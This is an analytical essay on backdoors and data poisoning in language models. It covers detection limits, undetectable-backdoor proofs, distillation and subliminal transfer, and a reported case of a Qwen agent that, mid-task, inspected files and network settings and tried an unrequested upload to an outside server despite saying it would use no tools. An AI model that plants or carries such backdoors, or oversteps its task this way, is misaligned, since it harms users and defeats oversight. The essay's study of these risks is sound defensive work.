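TrojAI's teams mainly used weight analysis and trigger inversion. In weight analysis, they checked a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. This was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had similar models for comparison, but it was much weaker on large ones. In trigger inversion, they worked backward to find an input that causes the bad behavior. This took more computing power but was probably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

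A detector built for image models often failed on language models, and adapting it took a lot of work. The program also found that models learn some exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data, which makes it harder to tell a planted backdoor from a flaw. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. They call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search.

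IARPA would benefit from further research on the subject, but it would also have benefited from announcing that years of funding had solved the problem. The Microsoft scanner, published shortly afterward in February 2026, gives some grounds for optimism. When a model leaks a fixed trigger phrase, a defender does not have to search every possible input. This helps little with triggers that depend on an idea or the course of a conversation.

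### Why weights are harder to read than a virus

An analyst who takes apart a virus reads processor instructions whose meanings the manufacturer has published. Michelangelo's code contained its trigger date, the comparison with the current date and the jump to the destructive part, and an analyst could follow them in order. Boot viruses were also tiny, since a disk sector held only 512 bytes.

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 billion bytes at two bytes per parameter. Computers can search a file that large quickly, so the main difficulty is working out what the parameters do. Each parameter is a number that gets multiplied and added together with thousands of others. It may contribute to many behaviors, and there is no documentation of what it is for. A rule learned in training can be spread across many parameters, with no date or phrase stored as text.

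A model's architecture is easier to check than its weights. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* describes backdoors that an attacker builds into the architecture, which is the sequence of calculations the model performs. These can leak one user's data to another when a server handles both requests together. A defender can trace which inputs can affect which outputs and prove that the requests stay separate. This check revealed unintended leaks in more than 200 models on Hugging Face. No comparable check exists to prove that a model never writes insecure code on purpose, partly because nobody can state that condition in terms of the weights.

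Some planted backdoors are nevertheless visible in the weights. Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons, while ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many. In a test, a detector built by an AI agent found 91.4 percent of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of the others, without needing the original model. Microsoft, however, says that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. The figures also don't cover attackers who know about the detector and might spread the changes more widely.

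Comparing a model with its original can also help find trained backdoors. Shone and Dunlap found that comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its earlier version helped auditors find hidden behavior. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method for finding what fine-tuning has added without the training data. Both approaches need a trustworthy original. If an attacker poisoned the original's training data, both versions have the backdoor and the comparison will not show it.

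### What the undetectability proof assumes

Detectors will probably improve, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical test can find certain backdoors. Their two main results make different assumptions about the defender.

In the first, the defender can run the model on any input but can't look inside. The trigger is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model misbehaves only when the input contains a valid signature, so the defender would have to forge one to find the backdoor. If that meant guessing one value out of 2¹²⁸, a defender who tried a trillion inputs a second for a century would have about 1 chance in 10¹⁷ of success.

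This result holds for any model, as long as nobody can forge the signatures. A defender who can read the weights might still find the backdoor by noticing the part that verifies signatures. Analysts of XZ Utils could likewise see the key check in its code.

The second result holds even when the defender can see all the weights and the training data, but it covers only simple kinds of models. In its main example, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. To tell them apart from truly random numbers, a defender would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. Language models also start with random numbers, but training changes those numbers, so the proof as it stands does not apply to language models.

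Both results assume that the attacker controls how the model is made and is good at cryptography. Someone who slips 250 documents into a web collection has much less control. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also showed in 2024 that, for some simple prediction tasks, a defender can remove even an undetectable backdoor, without being able to tell whether there was one.

The proof is most useful as a warning about clean scans. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner never raises a false alarm but misses 12 percent of backdoors, as Microsoft's did with the hostile reply. A clean scan would lower the chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 8,000. Nobody knows what share of backdoors the scanner could never find, but if it were half, and the scanner missed 12 percent of the rest, a clean scan would lower the chance only to about 1 in 1,800.

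### From laboratory rates to the harm forecast

The experiments provide numbers for parts of three of the five factors in a harm forecast.

| Factor | What experiments measured | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | Nothing | How many copies of each model people run |
| Share that are carriers | How little it takes to plant a backdoor, and how often detectors err | How many models in use have one |
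| Chance the trigger fires | How often some backdoors go off by accident | How often attackers would use the trigger |
| Chance the payload succeeds | How often the model produces the payload | How often other defenses stop it |
| Loss per success | Nothing | Any real loss |

Prevalence is the most tempting one to estimate, since anyone could run a detector on every public model and count the alarms. The share of models it flags would be

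share flagged = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

where *p* is the prevalence, *s* is the share of backdoored models that it catches and *f* is its false alarm rate. For the Lazarus detector, *s* was 0.914 and *f* was 0.097. If no model had a backdoor, it would flag 9.7 percent of them, which is about 317,000 of the 3.27 million repositories that Düzgün scanned on Hugging Face. If 1 model in 1,000 had the backdoor, it would flag 9.8 percent. The difference is far too small to measure unless someone knows the false alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged models would really have the backdoor.

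A forecaster who counted every alarm as a backdoored model would repeat the Michelangelo mistake on a larger scale. For estimating how many models have backdoors, a detector with a very low false alarm rate would be more useful than one that catches nearly every backdoor. Researchers could also examine a random sample of flagged models by hand, if they had a reliable way to confirm a backdoor.

Some backdoors go off by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each hostile-reply model 57 prompts without the trigger. Three versions of the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, gave the hostile reply to three or four of them. Most of the other models never did, although 57 prompts are too few to rule out a rate of a few percent. Even a rate of 1 percent would produce 100 hostile replies in 10,000 conversations, and users would complain. A backdoor that stays hidden in a popular model must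 therefore go off by accident very rarely, or do something that users don't notice. Otherwise, it goes off only when an attacker decides to trigger it, and laboratory tests can't measure that decision.

Lazarus's success rates of 84 to 99 percent with the larger set of examples are also easy to misuse, because they measure how often the model writes the attacker's command. To cause harm, the command must also run and reach something valuable. Microsoft recommends running an agent's commands in an isolated environment, limiting its network access and asking a person to approve risky actions. If such measures stopped nine commands in ten (an invented figure), a 99 percent success rate in the laboratory would become about 10 percent in use. The measures would also have to work for many users at once, because one popular checkpoint can put the same backdoor on all their machines.

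## Suspected backdoors in deployed models and who raises the alarm

Laboratory researchers know which models have a backdoor because they planted it, but people who suspect a deployed model have only odd behavior to go on and usually can't see the training data that might explain it. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, when the model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. Developers and security companies argued for the next few days about whether this was a backdoor.

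### One upload in a blocked test

Cohere made the incident public on October 26 in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Constantin (2026) explains in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that Cohere was running a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents the work of a security analyst. The model had to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads made with curl, a common file-transfer program.

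Instead of writing the rule, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings. It then used curl to send a short test string to a storage bucket in Alibaba's Beijing cloud, and checked whether the upload had worked. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that had never taken place.

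Cohere's test environment had no outside connection, so the upload failed. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. Cohere put the rate of such behavior at fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) repeats the company's calculation that, at this rate, the 10 million agent actions a large service might handle in a week would include up to 100 attempts.

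That calculation is uncertain because Cohere released only one example. If it was the only attempt in 200,000 calls, a number invented for illustration, chance alone would leave the true rate anywhere from about 1 in 8 million to 1 in 36,000, or between 1 and 280 attempts a week. The rate also comes from evaluation runs, and the one known attempt came during a task about curl. Agents that draft letters or sort invoices have less reason to write network commands.

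The clean re-run is some evidence against a trigger in the prompt. Backdoors planted in laboratory studies usually went off most of the time when their trigger was present, so if the prompt had contained one, the second run would probably have produced another upload. But one re-run can't rule out a trigger that works only occasionally, or one that depended on something the model wrote earlier in the first run.

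### Where each experiment started

To find out what had set the behavior off, Cohere used a technique called prefilling. It gave the model the beginning of the model's own earlier run plus an unfinished command, and had it complete the line hundreds of times. *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), which the security company Check Point published three days after Cohere's post, reports a similar test with 64 replays of the upload. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes where those replays began.

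| Experiment | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere, ordinary tests | The task | Fewer than 1 such call in 100,000 |
| Cohere, prefilled | Its earlier steps and the start of a command | An address that holds cloud access keys in 23% to 36% of completions |
| Cohere, prefilled further | The same, plus an option for saving a download | A web address in 92% of completions, up from 4% |
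| Check Point | The upload command, complete except for the destination | 52 different hosts in 64 replays |

Only the first row measures how often the model tries an upload that nobody asked for. In the other rows, the model had already begun a command when the experiment started, so the results show how it finishes that command. Check Point acknowledged this limit.

The jump from 4 to 92 percent need not indicate a trigger. The added option tells curl to save what it downloads, so the command needs an address, and any competent model would usually supply one. The figure also counts web addresses of every kind, and the command was a download, whereas the original incident was an upload.

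Constantin gives a more relevant number, the share of completions containing hosts on a watchlist that Cohere had drawn up. It rose from 0.5 percent to 23 percent, and the most common host was an Alibaba file service. If all of those hosts were among the web addresses in the table, they made up about an eighth of the addresses before Cohere added the option and a quarter afterward. Most of the 46-fold rise therefore came from the model writing more addresses. The doubled share could still be meaningful, but it is hard to interpret without the same test on other models.

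Check Point also swapped the order of two names in an earlier step, where the model checks whether curl and a similar program, wget, are installed. The swap changed how often the model then wrote a network command with curl. This looks more like ordinary text completion, which is sensitive to small changes in wording, than like a planted rule, which an attacker would want to work reliably.

### Attempt, destination, transfer and intent

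Wes separates four claims that many early reactions conflated: that the model started an upload, that it chose a particular destination, that data got out, and that someone intended this to happen.

The evidence for the attempt is good, although it comes from Cohere's own logs and the published trace ends before the command's result. Critics mostly disputed whether the attempt was strange. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, quotes professional writers of detection rules who thought the model might have been generating activity to test its rule against. Franzen points out that the rule was supposed to catch someone downloading a script and running it, while the model uploaded a string. The testing theory therefore explains why the model would use curl, but not why it chose an outside server.

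The destination is much less certain. Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, sent a request to the bucket after Cohere's announcement and got a response from Alibaba's cloud that no such bucket existed. The bucket might have existed during the test and disappeared since. But the 64 replays produced 52 different hosts, so no single host can have appeared more than 13 times, and some of the 52 were invalid or looked like local machines. If someone had trained the model to send data to one collection point, that address should have come up far more often. A made-up address can still be dangerous, because a stranger could register the name and wait for uploads, but this would be a slow way to steal anything if the model rarely repeats an address.

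No data got out. Franzen notes that even the blocked command contained only the test string, without the file list or network settings the model had just read. The access-key address in the prefilled tests is more worrying because an agent that fetched real keys there could do serious damage, although Cohere's test machine had no keys to fetch.

This would be a planted backdoor only if someone intended it, and the evidence of intent is weak. To train agents, companies like Alibaba put a model through thousands of practice environments and reward it for finishing tasks. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the dispute, explains that if those environments regularly saved files in Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. One would therefore expect an Alibaba address from either an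 innocent default or spying. Several developers compared the incident to an American model sending a file to Amazon's cloud, which would alarm few people in the United States.

A spy would also have had little use for this behavior. It occurred very rarely, sent a string with no information in it and left the whole command in the log. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said his company's models had picked up strange habits in training and that intent was very hard to attribute. Cohere says it can't distinguish between a training leftover and something deliberate.

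Even proof that Alibaba planted nothing would not rule out a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that someone can include poisoned data in a training set by accident. An outsider could have planted a backdoor without Alibaba's knowledge, although there is no evidence of that here either.

Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by October 27, and Reuters had tried to reach it outside business hours. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), an initially sceptical developer who read the traces found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. On November 12, Wes still considered the backdoor unproven, but advised against giving the model much freedom to act on its own.

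The advice makes sense whatever the cause. An agent that writes detection rules has no need to upload files to arbitrary servers, so its owner loses little by blocking such uploads. Cornelißen notes that people who use the model only for chat, without tools or a network connection, have no immediate problem, because a model can't upload anything by writing text.

### DeepSeek's insecure code

CrowdStrike's 2025 study of DeepSeek-R1 is stronger in one respect, because it identifies a possible trigger. The share of code with security flaws was about 8 percentage points higher when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. But that phrase introduces both an industrial control system and Tibet, so a fair test of the political explanation would compare instructions that differ only in the place name.

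CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of the instructions and ran each prompt five times, which gives 250 programs per variation. If those programs were independent, a gap of 8 points would be only a little more than twice its standard error. Among 121 variations, one or two gaps of that size could easily occur by chance. Using the same tasks throughout makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the finding should rest much more on whether the political phrases did worse as a group than on the result for Tibet alone.

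If the effect is real, it could be deliberate sabotage or, as CrowdStrike thinks more likely, a side effect of political training. The model also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. Those refusals show that political training visibly affects programming tasks, so a less visible effect on code quality would not be surprising.

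Sabotage also doesn't explain the numbers well. Nearly one in five programs had flaws anyway, and a saboteur who raised that rate by eight percentage points could not know which customers would get the additional flawed programs or whether the flaws would be useful.

### PoisonGPT as an "actual attack"

The intent behind PoisonGPT is certain because its makers announced it. In July 2023 the French startup Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model, so that it would name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. On a standard test, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that had made the original. Mithril then published what it had done, and Hugging Face disabled the copy.

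The company was demonstrating a risk while preparing to sell a tool for proving where a model came from. ATLAS, the American research organization MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists PoisonGPT as an exercise. But the 2025 edition of *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a widely used list of security risks, calls it "an actual attack".

The description could easily have changed as people summarized the case. Mithril did put an altered model on a public site under a misleading name, and a stranger could have downloaded it. A one-sentence summary can leave out who did it and why without being strictly false, and a writer who sees only that summary may then count the case as an attack in the wild.

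PoisonGPT counts as a laboratory specimen, like most of the viruses in IBM's collection, until someone shows that it deceived a user. It also had no secret trigger, since anyone who asked about the moon landing could get the wrong answer.

### Why there are so few confirmed cases

No one has confirmed a planted backdoor in Qwen or DeepSeek, and PoisonGPT was a demonstration, so none of the three is a confirmed case of an attacker using hidden behavior in a model's weights to harm the people who ran it. Microsoft has not seen Lazarus, its method of editing neurons, used in a real attack either. The closest thing to a working attack is the three Hugging Face files with doctored chat templates, where the trigger was in a script outside the weights. These are only a few well-known cases, though, and a confirmed one could be recorded in a company's private incident files.

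The shortage may mean that planted backdoors are rare, or that they exist and people fail to find them. Hughes and colleagues argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, and that an attacker who expected someone to inspect the training data would have cleaned it first. Cohere noticed a behavior as rare as Qwen's only because it was logging blocked commands, which many companies that run agents probably don't do.

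Poor detection better explains why unused backdoors go unreported than why used ones do. If a triggered model stole passwords or wiped files, its owner would have damage to investigate, although investigators might blame a careless employee or a malicious web page that the model had read. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is harder to recognize, even after someone uses it. The break-in would look like any other attack on badly written software, and few investigators would ask which model had written the faulty code years earlier.

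A third explanation is that attackers have easier methods, especially if they want money quickly. A password-stealing program disguised as a model works as soon as someone runs it. Editing a model's weights works only if the victim connects the model to useful tools, the trigger reaches the model, and the victim's software accepts the command in the form the model writes it.

This explanation is compatible with the first, because having easier alternatives is a reason for backdoors to be rare, but it applies mainly to criminals. The SolarWinds attackers spent months on a hidden route into a few valuable networks, and a government with similar aims might think a model backdoor worth the trouble. So the shortage of cases is moderately good evidence that criminals seldom use model backdoors, but much weaker evidence about what intelligence services have done, since they would use a trigger sparingly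 and choose a payload that was hard to trace.

Ordinary software flaws show how little a short list of cases can prove. The security company VulnCheck puts the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4 percent, according to a November 2026 report by Clubic, a French technology site. Suppose researchers had documented 50 unintended weaknesses in AI models and attackers exploited them at the same rate. The chance that none of the 50 had led to an attack would be

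0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.49

or about even. An empty record would then tell a forecaster almost nothing about whether models were safer than other software.

The 1.4 percent figure suits accidental weaknesses, such as DeepSeek's flawed code, because nobody created them for an attack. It would be a bad estimate for planted backdoors, because someone who plants one has a use for it, which presumably makes an attack more likely. The exception is a backdoor planted by a researcher, where the chance of an attack is close to zero.

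### Who gains from a warning

Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments as an alternative to depending on foreign suppliers. In its post, Cohere promotes those models and asks governments whether their restrictions on Chinese AI also cover models running on government computers. According to Bot Mutiny, the test came from Cohere's new security business, which is part of its planned purchase of AISLE. The timing was good for Cohere because the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products the week before.

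The market at stake is large. Cohere cites figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year before March 2026, and more than 30 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

A commercial interest doesn't make a warning wrong, whether the warning comes from Cohere or from the antivirus sellers of 1992. Cohere also gave outsiders much more to check than John McAfee gave reporters. It published the low rate, the clean re-run and the possible innocent cause, all of which weakened its story. When developers asked for more, it released the trace and a script for repeating its prefilled tests.

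Cohere published no results from the same test on its own models, or on Llama, DeepSeek or OpenAI's open-weight models, so readers can't tell whether Qwen is unusual. Its co-founder Nick Frosst warned about "Qwen models" in general, although the attempt came from one of them. Cohere's post also mentions more than 113,000 models derived from the Qwen family. Counting all of them as affected would repeat the mistake made in the Michelangelo scare. Reuters added the word "secretly" in its headline, although the model had written its command where Cohere could read it.

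Security companies gain from fear of AI agents whether or not any given backdoor is real. Check Point sells protection for agents. Its replays weakened the case for a planted backdoor, but a confused agent with access to a company's files is just as good a reason to buy that protection. CrowdStrike, another security vendor, also chose the less sinister explanation for its own finding. Both companies had customers even if the less sinister explanation was right, so they lost little by choosing it.

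Researchers depend on reputation and funding, and a paper that finds a hidden trigger helps them more than one that finds nothing. But some have spoken against their apparent interest. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that open weights alone can't rule out a backdoor when the training data is closed, and described how Nathan Lambert saw such doubts as an opportunity for Western open models, including OLMo, which Lambert's team builds. Lambert could have gained from a scare about Qwen, but in Sizov's retelling, TechCrunch links to one of his posts as an example of researchers dismissing the scare.

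Governments and companies on both sides have reasons, largely unrelated to any one test, to distrust foreign products. Hale (2026), in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*, reports that Alibaba barred its staff from using Anthropic's programming agent in July 2026 amid concern that the tool was tracking whether people used it from China. The complaint was about ordinary software on the user's computer, not hidden behavior in a model. A forecaster who counted bans as evidence of backdoors would be mixing political decisions with technical findings.

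### Who gains from silence

The people who can best explain an odd behavior often have the most to lose. Only Alibaba can check whether the environments it used to train Qwen saved files to that bucket. Its silence over the first two days is very weak evidence either way. An innocent explanation would help its reputation, but publishing one might reveal how it trains its models, and a company with something to hide would also keep quiet.

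A company that finds a backdoor in its own product could avoid lawsuits and lost customers by removing it in the next version and telling nobody. Customers who suffer a break-in have similar reasons to say little. Many developers also depend on free Chinese models and would have to pay for a replacement, so some people who play down warnings about those models have a financial interest too.

These interests also affect which models come under suspicion. Cohere and CrowdStrike, both based in North America, published findings about Chinese models. A company has less reason to publish the same test of its own model, and outsiders can't examine the weights of a closed model. If a list of suspects includes only Chinese models, it may reflect who did the testing more than where the backdoors are. Running the same tasks on every widely used model and publishing all the results, alarming or not,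 would show how much Chinese models really differ from the others.

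## Where the comparison with viruses breaks down

A model doesn't copy itself, so if someone did find a planted backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, a forecaster couldn't judge the harm by how fast it was spreading, as they might with a virus. Models also differ from viruses in how many people depend on a single copy, whether someone has to create the trigger, what the payload has permission to do and how people get rid of it. Some of these differences raise the expected harm and others lower it, so a forecaster can't simply scale the virus figures up or down.

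### How a backdoor gets from one model to another

In the epidemic model of diskette viruses, every infected PC passes the virus on at some rate without anyone intending it. A backdoored model does not pass its backdoor to a clean model running on the same server. The backdoor spreads only when someone copies the weights, fine-tunes them or trains another model on the backdoored model's output.

Developers often build new models from existing ones. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen in August 2026, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Hugging Face also found that developers were adding 180 to 210 a day, according to Constellation Research. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that 69 percent of all new derivatives in February were based on a Qwen model.

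If one Qwen model had a backdoor, most of these derivatives would not have it. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, so Hugging Face's count averages about 330 derivatives per model, though the popular ones have far more.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that revealed its confidential instructions when the input reached a certain length. After further training on an unrelated task, it did so only about 40 percent of the time. But its accuracy on the new task nearly matched a clean model's, so an ordinary performance check would have missed the backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that backdoors in agents also persisted through training on clean data. In those experiments, a quarter to half of the original training data was poisoned, which is more than most attackers could manage.

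Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", spreads backdoors less reliably. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used clean data to distill six models with known kinds of backdoor. The triggers worked less than 6 percent of the time in the students. Several had been weak in the teachers too, but one that worked 93 percent of the time in the teacher worked only 2 percent of the time in the student. Most triggers are rare strings, so the student never sees the teacher react to them. A backdoor that the researchers designed to survive distillation worked up to about 60 percent of the time in students.

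The results change if the trigger is in the data used for distillation. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) added a trigger to the end of 150 of their 3,000 prompts, and the students then gave the planted reply at least 95 percent of the time when the trigger was present. But Llama and Gemma students learned almost the same behavior from those 150 examples without a teacher. Only the smallest student, a Qwen model, needed one. A backdoor that seems to be inherited from another model can therefore be ordinary data poisoning.

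In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger way for traits to pass between models, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they prompted a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on the resulting numbers sometimes named cats as its favorite animal. The effect did not appear between unrelated models.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on and takes less computation. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In their best result with Qwen's default instructions, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers. Without those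 instructions, the figure was 13 percent, compared with 9 percent before training.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that hidden preferences can pass between unrelated models through short answers to everyday questions instead of numbers. The researchers instructed a teacher model to favor a target, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to it. Student models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Two kinds of filter caught less than 6 percent of the poisoned examples, even when given a full description of the attack.

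The researchers say that the strongest defenses reduced the effect only marginally, but their figures show larger reductions in some cases. When another model rewrote every answer, the share of tests in which GPT-4.1 students named Reagan as a favorite fell from 80 percent to 60, and the share for Stalin fell from 33 percent to 8. The researchers also built a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made a model favor Catholicism. The trigger was not very precise, since mentioning the United States had a similar but weaker effect.

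Phantom Transfer depends on the share of poisoned examples, unlike the backdoors in the 250-document experiment. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, and so were half the examples in the dataset with the trigger. An attacker would therefore have to supply much of a company's fine-tuning data. The attack also transmitted only a preference, and nobody has shown that it can transmit a command to steal passwords.

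Because backdoors depend on people to copy them, most will have a smaller share of carriers, since people rarely copy obscure models. A backdoor in a popular model starts with more carriers, possibly thousands on its first day. The chains of copying are short. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7 percent of model downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two rounds of derivation from the original. The number of carriers therefore depends mainly on the source model's popularity, which a forecaster can look up, and much less on a growth rate. The evidence for this is good for copying and fine-tuning, but weak for traits that pass through a model's output.

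### One model, many users

By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users in August, though TNW's *Gemini has a billion monthly users* warns against comparing monthly and weekly counts. When the Michelangelo virus struck, the world had about 60 million IBM-compatible PCs. One app can use several models, so these user counts are upper limits on how many people a single backdoored model could reach.

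Security experts had a similar worry about Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) called it a monoculture, like a region where every farmer plants the same crop. Windows made up 94 percent of consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, so a worm that could infect one machine could infect nearly all the others. Spare machines with the same flaw were no protection, as Maersk found with NotPetya. Geer and colleagues recommended using several kinds of system so that one attack could not reach them all.

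The report quoted mi2g's doubtful damage totals. Its publisher, a trade association, had also warned about Microsoft's dominance during the antitrust case against the company. But the report's argument about shared flaws holds regardless of those totals or who published it.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) identified three weaknesses in the report, which he had co-written. First, computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. The Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1 percent. Second, diversity is expensive because a company needs experts in each system, and one well-guarded system can be safer than two neglected ones. Third, two systems are not much more diverse than one, and an attacker who can break either may get into the whole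 network.

Differences between computers offer less protection with a hosted model, because all its users send their requests to the same weights. The software around the model still varies. Lazarus, for example, was much less reliable in an agent program that expected a different command format. The argument about cost is stronger for models than for PCs, because a provider with a billion users can afford defenses that most of those users could not.

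A simple calculation shows what diversity would change. Suppose that each model has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a backdoor.

| | Everyone uses one model | Ten equally popular models |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of users affected | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that anyone is affected | 1% | About 10% |
| Chance that everyone is affected | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |

With ten models, failures are more frequent but much smaller. The last figure assumes that the models fail independently, and they may not. Developers collect many of the same web pages, so one set of poisoned documents could end up in several models. If a company uses two of those models as a safeguard, both could have the same backdoor.

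Concentration therefore barely changes the average harm, but it raises the chance that a very large number of systems fail together. There is good evidence that a few models have most of the users. No known model backdoor has made many systems fail together, so the evidence that one could comes from worms and from reasoning about shared weights.

### Triggers nobody planted

Someone had to write the date check that triggered Michelangelo, but a model can acquire a trigger that appears nowhere in its training examples. Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor in a paper whose abstract Schneier (2026) reprints in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*. They trained a model on benevolent goals matching those of the good Terminator, the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the bad Terminator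 from the first film.

The likely explanation is that the model had already learned about the films in earlier training. In the first one, set in 1984, the robot arrives to kill someone. The new training examples taught the model to act as the character, and it drew on its earlier training for how the character behaves in that year. A person who checked the new examples for harmful goals would have found none.

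Betley and colleagues chose the character to see whether this would happen, so the setup was deliberate even though the examples contained no trigger. The experiment shows that filtering the data isn't enough to stop an attacker who knows this method. It is weaker evidence that developers will create such a trigger by accident.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to an accidental backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers 8.7 percent of the time when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip, but never when the question was about a road trip.

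The researchers also mixed insecure code into ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o on the result. When 20 percent of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. That rose to 22.3 percent when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code examples. Some misalignment of this kind remained even when the researchers trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. Developers who tried to repair a model this way could mistakenly judge it safe because their usual tests contain no code.

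Another repair, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction requesting the bad behavior to the training examples that show it. The model is meant to connect the behavior with the instruction and behave well without it. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions similar to the one used in training could bring the behavior back, even if they had the opposite meaning. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting on its production models, though under conditions in which Dubiński and colleagues found this problem to be smaller. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as "small-scale and artificial".

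Other experiments suggest the effect is real but varies between set-ups. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found surprising triggers after inoculation prompting in some set-ups, but no clear new ones in another. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers were prompts that produced activity inside the model similar to that produced by the original instruction. Because a developer knows that instruction, they could use this finding to choose which prompts to test.

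Tools for finding planted backdoors may be little help with inductive ones. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) identified internal features that several kinds of planted backdoor share. In a model with an inductive backdoor, those features did not respond strongly, and adjusting them did not reliably stop the behavior.

Triggers that nobody planted raise the share of carriers, because a model can become one without an attacker. They are also more likely to fire, because ordinary users can supply them by chance. If one conversation in 10,000 mentioned a fishing trip (an invented figure), the model trained on recipes would give about nine bad answers per million conversations, while a model with a secret trigger phrase might give none for years.

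Each success probably causes less loss, because nobody has chosen the victim or the moment, and many of the answers would be offensive or useless rather than damaging. Users could also notice and complain, though they may not notice insecure code. All the measurements come from laboratory models, so nobody knows how many released models have triggers like these.

### What the payload is allowed to do

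A program on a 1992 PC had almost complete control over the machine. DOS did not restrict which programs could write to the disk, so Michelangelo could overwrite any data there. But it could rarely reach beyond that PC, its diskettes and perhaps a shared office drive. Once the trigger fired, the virus was almost certain to destroy data, and the loss was limited to roughly the value of what was on the disk.

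A language model on its own can only produce text, and other software controls whether that text leads to any action. An agent's permissions are the rules in that software about which tools the model can use, which accounts and files those tools can open, and which actions need a person's approval.

Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices, and the agent's model has a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. An attacker can mail the company an invoice containing the phrase, without first breaking into anything. If the agent can only enter amounts in a spreadsheet, the worst result is a false entry. If it can also read the company's files and send e-mail, it could send customer records to the attacker. If it can make payments, it could pay the attacker directly.

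Permissions work well against actions the agent never needs, such as running programs, but less well against misuse of actions it does need. The software can check that the agent may send e-mail, but it can't easily tell whether the owner wanted a particular message. A person can review each action, though someone who approves 200 routine payments a day may not look closely at the next one.

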